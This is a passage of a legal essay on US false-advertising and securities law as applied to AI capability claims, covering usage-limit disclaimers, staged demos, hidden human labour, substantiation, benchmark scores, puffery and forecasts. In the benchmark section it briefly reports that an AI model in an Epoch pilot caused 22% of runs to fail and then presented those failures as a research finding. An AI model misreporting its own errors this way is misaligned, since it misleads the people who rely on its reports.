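Under the FTC's rule on messages with two reasonable meanings, ambiguity counts against the seller, but it helped the sellers in *Moore* and *McGinity*. *Whiteside* largely reconciles the rule with those decisions. Someone who reads "Nature Fusion" can tell that she has learned very little, so she would naturally turn the bottle over, whereas someone who reads "plant-based wipes" thinks she has understood and has no reason to look further. A disclaimer therefore deserves more weight when the claim leaves people with an obvious question. By that standard, "agentic bookkeeping" probably prompts buyers to check the details, but "replaces an accountant" does not.

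*Moore* may be the most useful of these cases to AI developers, because the court treated common knowledge as a partial substitute for a disclaimer. A developer could argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, just as everyone knows bees wander. The florist may well have known that an agent sometimes errs, but that would not have led her to expect a serious error in more than a third of jobs, and she could not have learned this from the product's price or packaging.

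### "20x more usage" with an asterisk

*Kahn v. Anthropic* applies these rules to an AI subscription. Anthropic sells monthly plans for its AI model, Claude. Pro costs $17 to $20, and the two Max plans cost $100 and $200 when the suit began. Anthropic advertised the Max plans as giving "5x" and "20x more usage than Pro". Those multiples held for each five-hour session, but Anthropic also capped weekly use and did not raise the weekly caps by the same multiples.

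The weekly figures come from emails that Anthropic sent subscribers around 28 July 2025 to announce the caps. *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (Kahn, 2026) puts the emails side by side. The emails gave typical hours with Sonnet 4, one of several Claude models. The last column is each plan's price divided by its weekly multiple, with Pro priced at $20.

| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised multiple of Pro | Weekly hours with Sonnet 4 | Weekly multiple of Pro | Price per Pro-sized allowance |
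|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17–20 | 1 | 40–80 | 1 | $20 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 | 140–280 | 3.5 | about $29 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 | 240–480 | 6 | about $33 |

Anthropic promoted the $200 plan as a 50% saving. That is correct for usage per session, because the plan costs twice as much as the $100 plan and provides four times the usage. But the $200 plan was the most expensive way to buy Claude per unit of weekly usage, according to the plaintiffs' figures.

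Kahn also alleged that one full session on the $200 plan could use up 15% of the week's allowance. At that rate a subscriber would run out after six or seven full sessions. A Pro subscriber's sessions are a twentieth of the size and the weekly allowance is a sixth, so, if the 15% figure applies to the same model, Pro would allow many more of them:

Full Pro sessions in a week = (1 ÷ 0.15) × (20 ÷ 6) ≈ 22

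This arithmetic gives Anthropic's reading some support. Someone who works in bursts and fills no more than six sessions a week gets twenty times as much as a Pro subscriber who fills the same number. Only heavier, steadier users lose this benefit, but they are the people most likely to pay $200 a month.

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its plan terms clearly referred to extra usage per session and that the plaintiffs needed "impermissible leaps" to conclude otherwise, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). Magistrate Judge Alex Tse disagreed on the main point. Tse reasoned that customers pay by the month and could plausibly take "20x more usage" to mean twenty times more per month (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, 6 November 2026). The order cites *Bodenburg* and *Whiteside* for the principle that courts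 rarely dismiss such claims without evidence.

Anthropic also defended itself by pointing to the asterisk it had put after "more usage" on one of its main sales pages. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) reported that the accompanying statement told readers only that usage limits applied. According to Kahn, readers who clicked on "usage limits" reached a page of tips and had to follow another link to an article about the Max plans. Tse found that the explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages", as quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (2026).

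The disclaimer's wording was a problem as well as its distance from the claim. "Usage limits apply" would be just as true of a plan whose weekly limit was twenty times Pro's, so a customer who read it would have no reason to doubt the multiple. Printing it in large type beside the price would not have helped much. Adding "per five-hour session" would have helped, and that phrase is about as long as Kimberly-Clark's "70%+ by weight".

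According to Kahn's complaint, Anthropic launched the Max plans in April 2025 and announced the weekly caps about three months later. The advertised multiples may therefore have been accurate over a whole month at first, and become misleading when the company changed the service without changing the wording. Developers change AI products constantly, so even a claim that someone checked carefully at launch can become misleading in the same way.

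The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Tse assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not find that Anthropic had misled anyone. Solomon Smith, the other plaintiff, can pursue a claim under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, and both plaintiffs can pursue claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under the same Act because he hadn't shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. As Constantin reported, Tse also dismissed the claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising statutes. The plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend their complaint. If they did not, Anthropic had until 16 December to answer the existing one.

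Anthropic will have decent arguments once there is evidence to weigh. Kahn subscribed to Pro in June 2025, moved to the $100 plan in January 2026 and to the $200 plan in April. He had used capped plans for months by then, and a jury may wonder how much the advertisement could still have misled him. He would answer that Anthropic told each group of subscribers only its own hours, so nobody could compare the plans. The angry customers quoted in his complaint are evidence that some people felt cheated, but not of how many reasonable buyers misunderstood the advertisement. A copy test with "per five-hour session" added to the control version would come much closer to measuring that.

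The case also concerns limits on how much customers can use Claude, rather than what Claude can do. Tse's reasoning about hyperlinks should carry over to claims about ability, since a buyer is no more likely to follow two links to learn an error rate than to learn a usage limit. But claims about ability are harder to test. Kahn could check the advertised multiple with four divisions, while testing whether an agent can replace an accountant requires agreeing on what an accountant does and running the agent on enough real work.

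In November 2026 Anthropic replaced the $200 plan with one called Ultra. Radar Digital reported that Ultra costs the same and that the company advertises it as having ten times Pro's weekly capacity. This shows that Anthropic could state a weekly multiple on a sales page, though it doesn't establish that the old wording was deceptive.

### "Available now"

Apple faced a similar complaint about when customers would get a product, in a dispute that began outside the courts. Its web page for Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones and other Apple devices, had the words "Available Now" above a list that included features Apple had not released when the iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024. Apple later postponed one of them, a more capable version of its assistant, Siri.

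In April 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, found that the page gave the impression that every feature listed was ready. Apple had explained in footnotes and small print that some features would come later, but the NAD considered these disclosures insufficiently clear and conspicuous and too far from the claim. It recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that customers could use by then, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

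Apple had a point, since it had released most of the listed features before the NAD published its decision. But customers who bought the phone in September could not remake that choice. For features still unreleased, a footnote reading "coming later" contradicts "available now". Apple could have avoided the problem by listing finished and planned features under separate headings, without a footnote.

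The NAD cannot fine anyone, and its findings don't bind a judge. Buyers had already filed a proposed class action against Apple in California federal court in March 2025, alleging that the advertising had led them to pay for features that did not exist. To recover money, they need to show more than the NAD required, including that the advertising affected what they bought or how much they paid.

### Tesla's product names in California

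Tesla's disclaimer was better than Anthropic's or Apple's because it plainly addressed what a buyer might misunderstand. Tesla told buyers on its website that its driver-assistance features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, still accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It argued that the disclaimer contradicted the product names and so could not correct the impression they gave.

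Tesla marketed its cars using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". From May 2021 it also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The cars could not drive themselves then or when the DMV ruled. Tesla argued that its many disclosures kept the names from misleading anyone, and asked an administrative judge to dismiss the DMV's case. The judge refused in June 2024 without deciding who was right, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

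After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that both names were misleading despite the disclaimers and violated state law. The DMV adopted those findings on 16 December. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, reported that the judge had considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing, and that Tesla had its own polling expert. Unlike the decision in *Kahn*, this one came after a hearing on the evidence.

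The judge objected that Tesla had followed an unlawful tradition of deliberately using ambiguity to mislead customers "while maintaining some level of deniability about the intended meaning", but did not find "Autopilot" to be "unambiguously false". The ambiguity was itself the offence, whereas in *McGinity* an ambiguous product name led the court to consider the back label, and the company won.

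Tesla can fairly reply that an aircraft's autopilot doesn't replace the pilot, who still watches the instruments, so the name is accurate and the disclaimer only clarifies it. But few car buyers are pilots, and they read the name alongside "Full Self-Driving" and a sentence about trips that require no action from the driver. Researchers have surveyed drivers about what such names suggest, which is better evidence than a dictionary definition. A buyer who takes "Autopilot" to mean that the car drives itself wouldn't see a need for more information, so the name probably wouldn't count as ambiguous under *Whiteside*.

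The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. According to Mui and Nieves (2025), in *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*, DMV director Steve Gordon called this "one more chance" and said the company was very important to the state. Tesla avoided the suspension by no longer using the word in its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It made the change nearly five years after the advertising at issue began, but within about two months of a halt to California sales becoming a real prospect.

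Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted the change. Strictly, the new name is hard to reconcile with the rule against contradiction, since a car that needs supervision does not fully drive itself. But anyone who reads the name also reads the limit. The DMV seems to have decided that this was enough, or at least that the remaining problem didn't justify a suspension. Following the FTC's advice to rethink a claim that needs so much correcting would probably have meant choosing a different name.

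In February 2026 Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to set aside the DMV's order, calling it "deeply flawed" and objecting that it "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). By then Tesla had complied and no longer faced a suspension. It probably went to court anyway because an official finding of false advertising is useful to anyone suing it over a refund or a crash like the one that killed Naibel Benavides.

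## Demonstrations and test scores as proof of capability

Tesla's product names suggested a car that drives itself, and its 2016 video appeared to prove that the car could. A demonstration persuades people more than a name because they think they have seen the evidence for themselves. A company that demonstrates a product usually claims both that the product did the task shown and that it will do the same for the viewer. The first claim was true of the bookkeeping agent, which closed the bakery's books in twelve minutes. The second was false for many customers, since the agent made a serious error in 38 of 100 comparable jobs.

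One success on stage is poor evidence for the second claim, especially if the company chooses which attempt the public sees. Suppose the company films the agent doing three sets of accounts and shows the best one. If the attempts are independent:

Chance of at least one clean take = 1 − 0.38³ ≈ 95%

If a company films ten attempts by an agent that fails nine times in ten, it has about a 65% chance of getting at least one clean take. An audience that sees only that take can't distinguish the agent from a reliable one.

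### The sandpaper shave

The leading American case on faked demonstrations concerns television commercials for Palmolive Rapid Shave, a shaving cream. In the commercials, someone spread the cream on what looked like sandpaper and immediately shaved it clean with a single stroke of a razor. The announcer made both of the claims that a demonstration makes, telling viewers that this "proved" the cream's moisturizing power and that it would work the same way "for you" (U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, 1962).

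The sandpaper was loose sand on plexiglass. The FTC found that real coarse sandpaper had to soak for an hour before it could be shaved, and that even fine sandpaper could not be shaved immediately (U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, 1963). The FTC (1961) ordered Colgate-Palmolive and its advertising agency to stop, in terms broad enough to cover almost any undisclosed simulation on television. The appeals court set that order aside, then rejected a narrower one the FTC wrote to replace it.

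In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FTC, holding that advertisers deceive viewers if an undisclosed mock-up makes them think they are watching a real test that proves a claim. This applies even if the product claim is true, because a false statement about any fact that helps persuade people to buy can be deceptive. Colgate had defended its mock-up by arguing that real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on television, but the Court thought that an advertiser who can't film a convincing test has to find another way to promote the product.

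Justice Harlan, dissenting in part, replied that viewers buy the cream, not the studio experiment. If the cream can shave sandpaper at home, a prop that shows this on television misleads nobody about what they will get. This argument is fair when the product works as shown, but it depends on viewers being able to trust the advertiser that it does, and the advertiser was offering the test as a reason not to rely on its word alone.

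The ruling lets advertisers use a simulation if they tell viewers that it is one, or a prop if they don't offer it as proof. The Court's example was mashed potato standing in for ice cream, which would melt under studio lights. The potato is harmless as part of the scenery, but deceptive if the advertiser invites viewers to judge the ice cream's rich texture from it. The ruling also doesn't forbid a company to film ten real attempts and show the best. Under the ordinary test, whether that is deceptive depends on what the whole message conveys about typical results.

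### Tesla's drive and Google's duck

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through streets and into a parking space. Musk promoted it with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)", as This Is Tucson reported. In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified under oath about how the company had made it. *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), a Reuters account published by Claims Journal, reports that the car in the video stopped at red lights and pulled away on green, which Tesla's deployed system could not do. The team had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, and drivers took control during practice runs. One test car hit a fence while trying to park.

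Tesla did not tell viewers any of this. Musk had reportedly assured staff that the publicity would not present the video as something the car could already do, but The Drive noted that the opening text described Autopilot in the present tense. Xural's *Tesla’s 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company’s engineer testifies* reports Elluswamy's testimony that the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". If Tesla had labelled the video that way, viewers would have had little reason to treat it as evidence of what the car on sale could do.

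Tesla's video was less fake than the sandpaper, because a real car did drive the route. But the special map, much like the plexiglass, helped the product pass a test that the version on sale would have failed. Musk's claim that "Tesla drives itself" makes it hard to accept the strongest objection to applying *Colgate-Palmolive*, which is that Tesla was showing a prototype and people expect prototypes to have help.

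The testimony came from a suit by the family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed in California. Fortune (2023) reported that the Department of Justice had also been conducting a criminal investigation since 2021. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reported that the video was still in the archive of Tesla's website when the testimony became public in January 2023. Tesla settled with the Huang family in April 2024. The Benavides family's lawyers then used the video in the Key Largo case.

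Google released the video "Hands-on with Gemini" on 6 December 2023 to introduce a new family of AI models. Google's staff had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage, but in the video a voice comments as if the AI were watching and listening while someone draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures. For one scene, the staff showed Gemini the three gestures of rock, paper, scissors together and added a hint that this was a game, but in the video it seems to recognise the game from the silent gestures alone.

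Google disclosed under the YouTube video that it had reduced the delay and shortened Gemini's answers. It explained the rest of how it made the video in a separate blog post for developers, with examples of the prompts. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported the next day how the video differed from the actual interaction, and Google confirmed that it had used still frames and text. A leader of the Gemini project defended the video, saying that the prompts and outputs were real and that Google had made it to inspire developers.

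That defence is strong for developers who read the post, because they could copy the prompts and try them. But Google showed the video to the general public, and the note on YouTube may have reassured people more than it informed them, because someone who reads that Google cut the delays will assume it cut nothing else important. Under *Colgate-Palmolive*, the problem for Google is that the video looks like a live test. An on-screen line reading "simulated from still images and typed prompts" would probably have solved it.

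Tesla's video was the more serious of the two. Anyone with access to Gemini could quickly find out that it didn't watch them draw, but a driver might not find out that a car can't handle a junction until it crashes.

### People behind the AI

Companies can also fake a demonstration by having people do the AI's work. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had misled investors about the voice system it sold to fast-food chains for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto had also used another company's speech technology for a time without disclosing it. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances.

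The startup Nate made a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any website with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI made the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand.

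Both cases were brought under investor law, and investors clearly have an interest in whether software does the work, because software can serve a million more customers cheaply, while a call centre has to hire. It is less clear whether customers were deceived about something that mattered to them. The florist might not care if a person in Manila had secretly prepared her return, provided it was right, but she would care if she had chosen the agent to keep strangers away from her bank statements. A restaurant chain would care if it expected the price to fall as the software improved. *Colgate-Palmolive* supports a deception claim in such cases even when the service works, but the FTC would still have to show that the hidden workers could have affected the customer's choice.

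### Evidence before the claim

Under the FTC's substantiation rule, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a company can break the law even if nobody proves its claim false. The theory is that anyone who states a fact about a product also implies that there is some evidence for it. Evidence that the company gathers after a complaint doesn't satisfy the rule.

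How much evidence is reasonable depends on six factors, which the FTC took from a 1972 case against Pfizer over a sunburn treatment: the type of claim, the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. For the bookkeeping agent, most of these favour a high standard. Customers can't spot its errors, which bring penalties, and a developer can test the agent on a hundred old sets of accounts fairly cheaply. The benefit of a true claim favours a lower standard, because a rule that demands years of trials would keep a useful product from people who can't afford an accountant.

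The rule is stricter when the advertiser cites evidence. A company that advertises "tests prove it" or "98% accurate in independent trials" must have at least the evidence it claims or implies. POM's line about $34 million in medical research raised this issue because readers could take it to mean the research had established the benefits.

A demonstration provides very little substantiation. Suppose a company wants to claim, with the usual 95% confidence, that its agent completes at least 95% of jobs without a serious error. If it tests the agent on a random sample of jobs and sees no failures, it needs *n* jobs, where:

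0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 59

After one success, the company can only say with the same confidence that the true success rate is at least 5%. The FTC has no such formula, but an expert witness might well do this calculation. The bookkeeping company is in a worse position than a company that never ran a test, because its own researchers measured and published a 38% failure rate.

The FTC applied the rule to a similar claim in its case against DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The company promised customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and generate valid legal documents in no time. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the chatbot's work. An order finalised in early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming without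 evidence that its service performs like a lawyer. A court could judge the claim "replaces an accountant" the same way, without deciding how often the agent fails.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the model only for academic writing, although the company said it had used a wider range of material, including blog posts. An order finalised in August 2025 requires the company to have reliable evidence for such claims.

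A detector might do very well on academic abstracts and be nearly useless on a student's blog. A figure like 98% is fair only if the company tested the kind of text that customers will check, or says which kind it tested.

### What changed at the FTC in 2025 and 2026

The DoNotPay case began under the Biden administration as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases the FTC announced in September 2024. Three of them involved deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith. Another was against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others and obtained an order banning it from offering any service that generates reviews.

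In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the agency set aside the Rytr order, which Inside Privacy described as the first FTC action to implement the plan. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the complaint never identified a published false review. Records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, had dissented in 2024, arguing that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

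Fox Rothschild (2026), a law firm, saw this as a shift of focus from technology that someone might misuse to the misuse itself. That seems right, and it doesn't change the law on capability claims. Nobody had accused Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do. In the same order, the FTC promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. Since then, the FTC has finalised the "Active Listening" orders and opened an investigation of leading AI firms (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms*).

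On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC is warning companies against altering or steering a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. The legal theory is that developers who market their AI as helpful imply that it gives the most accurate answers available. Consumers come to expect this, so a developer deceives them if it steers the answers towards some other goal without telling them. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that the risk is greatest for developers that don't clearly disclose such changes.

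Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objected that the FTC's AI policy proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its chatbot says. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government should not decide what is true.

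Under the overall impression test, the first objection is stronger. In *Kraft*, the FTC derived an implied claim from particular words and pictures in particular commercials, whereas in this proposal it derives one from the general tone of an industry's marketing. People may well expect a chatbot's answers to be accurate, but it would take a copy test to find out whether they also expect that nobody has steered those answers. The FTC is also taking an unusually broad view of what advertising can imply, even though it had just criticised its previous leadership for overreaching against Rytr.

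### When a true score misleads

A model's performance on a benchmark can differ greatly from its performance on a buyer's own work, which is usually what the buyer wants to know about. Benchmark scores seem like the safest kind of capability claim because a benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of grading, which makes the score precise and lets others check it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, human judges found its work at least as good as a paid professional's in 15.8% of cases. This was the highest rate so far, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor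 Automation*. An advertiser could accurately cite the first score to suggest that the model is like a brilliant employee, or the second to suggest that it is like a poor one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared benchmark results with its own staff's work. It gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that the models finished 65% of the jobs. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as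 a discovery about the models it was testing.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. Yet the two nearly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

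OpenAI could accurately advertise its model as "joint first on the Epoch index", but an office manager could easily conclude from this that the two models were equally good at office work. The report is some evidence that this conclusion is false, but its October version used only 11 tasks, all from one small organisation whose own staff did the marking. An accounting firm might find a smaller gap, or a gap in the other direction.

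Averages hide differences even between benchmarks. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A programmer who chose by overall score would have bought the weaker model for her job.

A model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI's launch chart gave GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model achieved that score with a special harness, the program and tools that surround a model during a test. Buntz (2026) reported in Research & Development World that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. Fortune (2026) reported that the benchmark's creator had confirmed both results, to within rounding, and that the lower one still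 beat every other publicly available model. Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed several figures around the time of publication, which the company called normal checking.

The choice of harness is defensible. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI products, pointed out that the special harness carries the model's reasoning over from one step to the next, and that if OpenAI's own products do this too, the higher score may be closer to what customers get. MindStudio objected to the chart, which compared that score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The 99.9% may therefore be a fair claim about GPT-6 Astra but misleading about its lead over the older models. Kraft's comparison with imitation slices had a similar problem.

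Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in the original FrontierMath, and scores rose across the board after it corrected them, so developers had been advertising figures that were too low. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more. A developer that relies on a flawed benchmark in good faith hasn't lied, but the substantiation rule still requires reliable evidence.

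### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that a company that reports a score and the test conditions is claiming only that score. It can't test its model on every customer's work, and a standard test lets buyers compare products. If the law treats each score as a promise about performance on real jobs, companies will publish fewer scores and make more vague claims. Carmakers advertise official fuel economy estimates, and the FTC's guidance allows this if they identify the figures as estimates, even though few drivers match the test exactly.

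This is convincing for a table in a system card, where most readers know what a benchmark is and the test conditions usually appear near the score. It is less convincing when a company uses the score to support a broader promise. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that the model can fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, and that its improvements also show in its "state-of-the-art evaluation results". It gave a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and explained in the text that the timings came from simulations. The reporting is fairly careful, but OpenAI presents the score as evidence that the model can do office chores, so it would have trouble arguing that it was making a claim only about OSWorld.

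The fuel economy comparison also has a weakness. Drivers have decades of experience with miles per gallon and can check the figure at their next few fill-ups. Few buyers of an AI agent know what share of a benchmark's tasks resemble theirs, or that a small error rate on short tasks can become a large one on long jobs.

Suppose the bookkeeping company advertises its agent as "99% accurate", and that this is its true score on a benchmark of single ledger entries. If a tax return depends on 48 such entries, one wrong entry spoils it, and the errors are independent:

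Chance of a correct return = 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 62%

The remaining 38% is the failure rate in the system card. The company could add "on single ledger entries" to its claim, and its engineers would understand what that leaves out. The florist probably would not, since she would have to know how many entries her return depends on and then raise 0.99 to that power. A better line would be "62 of 100 test returns had no serious error", which comes from a test the company's researchers have already done.

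## Executives' boasts, opinions and forecasts

It is often unclear what would prove an executive's remark wrong, whereas other people can rerun a benchmark. When a customer, investor or regulator challenges such a remark, the company can argue that it was puffery (a boast too vague for a reasonable person to rely on), an opinion, a forecast, or not advertising at all.

Suppose that a week after the launch, the bookkeeping company's chief executive makes three remarks on a business podcast:

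- "This is the most exciting thing to happen to accounting in 500 years."
- "I believe it already does better work than most accountants."
- "By next April it will get 99 returns in 100 right."

By then the company's researchers have published the system card, with its serious errors in 38 of 100 jobs.

### Puffery

In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC said it would generally not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. To identify such puffery, courts mostly ask whether a claim is specific enough to measure. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute between sellers of grass seed, the Ninth Circuit treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but not the claim "50% Less Mowing", because a rival could test it.

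The remark about 500 years is puffery, since nobody could show that something else was more exciting, but the promise of 99 returns in 100 is not. "Better work than most accountants" is harder to classify. Courts often dismiss general claims of superiority, but a shop owner deciding whether to keep paying her accountant might well rely on this one.

Context can also turn a boast into a factual claim. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 the Fifth Circuit held that the slogan was puffery by itself but became misleading when Papa John's used it with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't proved that the claim affected what people bought. The podcast remark came after a launch at which the agent closed a bakery's books in twelve minutes, which gives "better work" a fairly definite meaning.

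The puffery defence assumes that people can recognise an exaggeration, which is harder with AI than with a familiar product like pizza. Some models do outperform experts on some tests, so an ordinary listener can't easily tell whether "superhuman" is an exaggeration or describes a test result. Critics of the defence also argue that companies wouldn't pay for boasts that nobody believed, though this goes a little too far, since a slogan can attract attention without convincing anyone of a fact.

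### Opinions

The leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing home residents. Before selling shares to the public, it told investors in its SEC registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

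The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Its example was a chief executive who claims that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor has already released a sharper one, her statement is false even if she didn't know about it. If she had said "I believe" they do, her statement would be true, because she did believe it and had admitted that she might be wrong.

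Those two words don't protect a speaker who doesn't hold the opinion, or a false fact inside the sentence, such as "because we use a patented technology" when the company has no such patent. An opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company might say it believes its conduct is lawful without disclosing that it never consulted a lawyer. But a company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. The Court thought investors would not expect to hear that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues.

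The bookkeeping executive may sincerely believe that the agent does better work than most accountants, and may never have opened the system card. But listeners would assume the opinion fits what the company knows, and the company knows about the 38 failures. Unless accountants do about as badly, omitting those failures makes the opinion misleading. Adding "I believe" to the 99-in-100 promise wouldn't help much either, because, as the Court observed, people expect more investigation behind a precise figure ("1.3 million TVs in our warehouse") than behind a general statement ("enough supply on hand").

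The company could reply that a podcast is not a registration statement. *Omnicare* gives this some support, because the Court contrasted lawyers' carefully drafted filings with the offhand judgments people make in daily life. But the Court also relied on an older common-law principle that when people who know much more than their listeners give an opinion, they imply that they know facts to justify it. An executive discussing the company's own product is in that position, even on a podcast. Similarly, under the FTC's 1983 statement, an opinion given to consumers can be deceptive if the speaker misrepresents its basis or if people reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

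### Forecasts and the safe harbour

Nobody could prove on the day of the podcast that the agent would miss its April target. Since 1995, U.S. securities law has protected forecasts through a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which covers financial projections and management's plans, including plans for products. Under *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, a company can defeat a private suit by showing that it identified the statement as forward-looking and included "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could cause a different result. The company also wins if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

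Horwich argues in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that, because either route is enough, good cautions are a complete defence even for a speaker who knew the forecast was false. This follows the wording of the statute, but it leads to the strange result that the chief executive could promise 99 in 100, knowing that the engineers had given up on it, and avoid liability if the lawyers had listed the right risks.

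On one view, a caution isn't "meaningful" if it leaves out the main problem the company already knows about. Cydney Posner, of the law firm Cooley, describes a Second Circuit case in which the judges avoided that question by finding the company's caution about "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" too vague to count. Tesla, by contrast, had published fairly specific warnings about production delays before it missed a target of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. The law firm Davis Polk (2021) reported that the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit.

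An executive who gives a forecast aloud only has to tell the audience that it is a forecast, that results might differ materially, and which readily available document explains why, without reading out the risks. Disclosures that people have to look up protect a company much less under consumer law, as Anthropic found with the two hyperlinks in *Kahn*.

The safe harbour applies only in private suits, so the SEC can still act. It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic, which filed an amended registration statement on 10 November 2026, therefore can't use it for forecasts connected with its offering. If the bookkeeping company is a private start-up, it can't use the safe harbour either.

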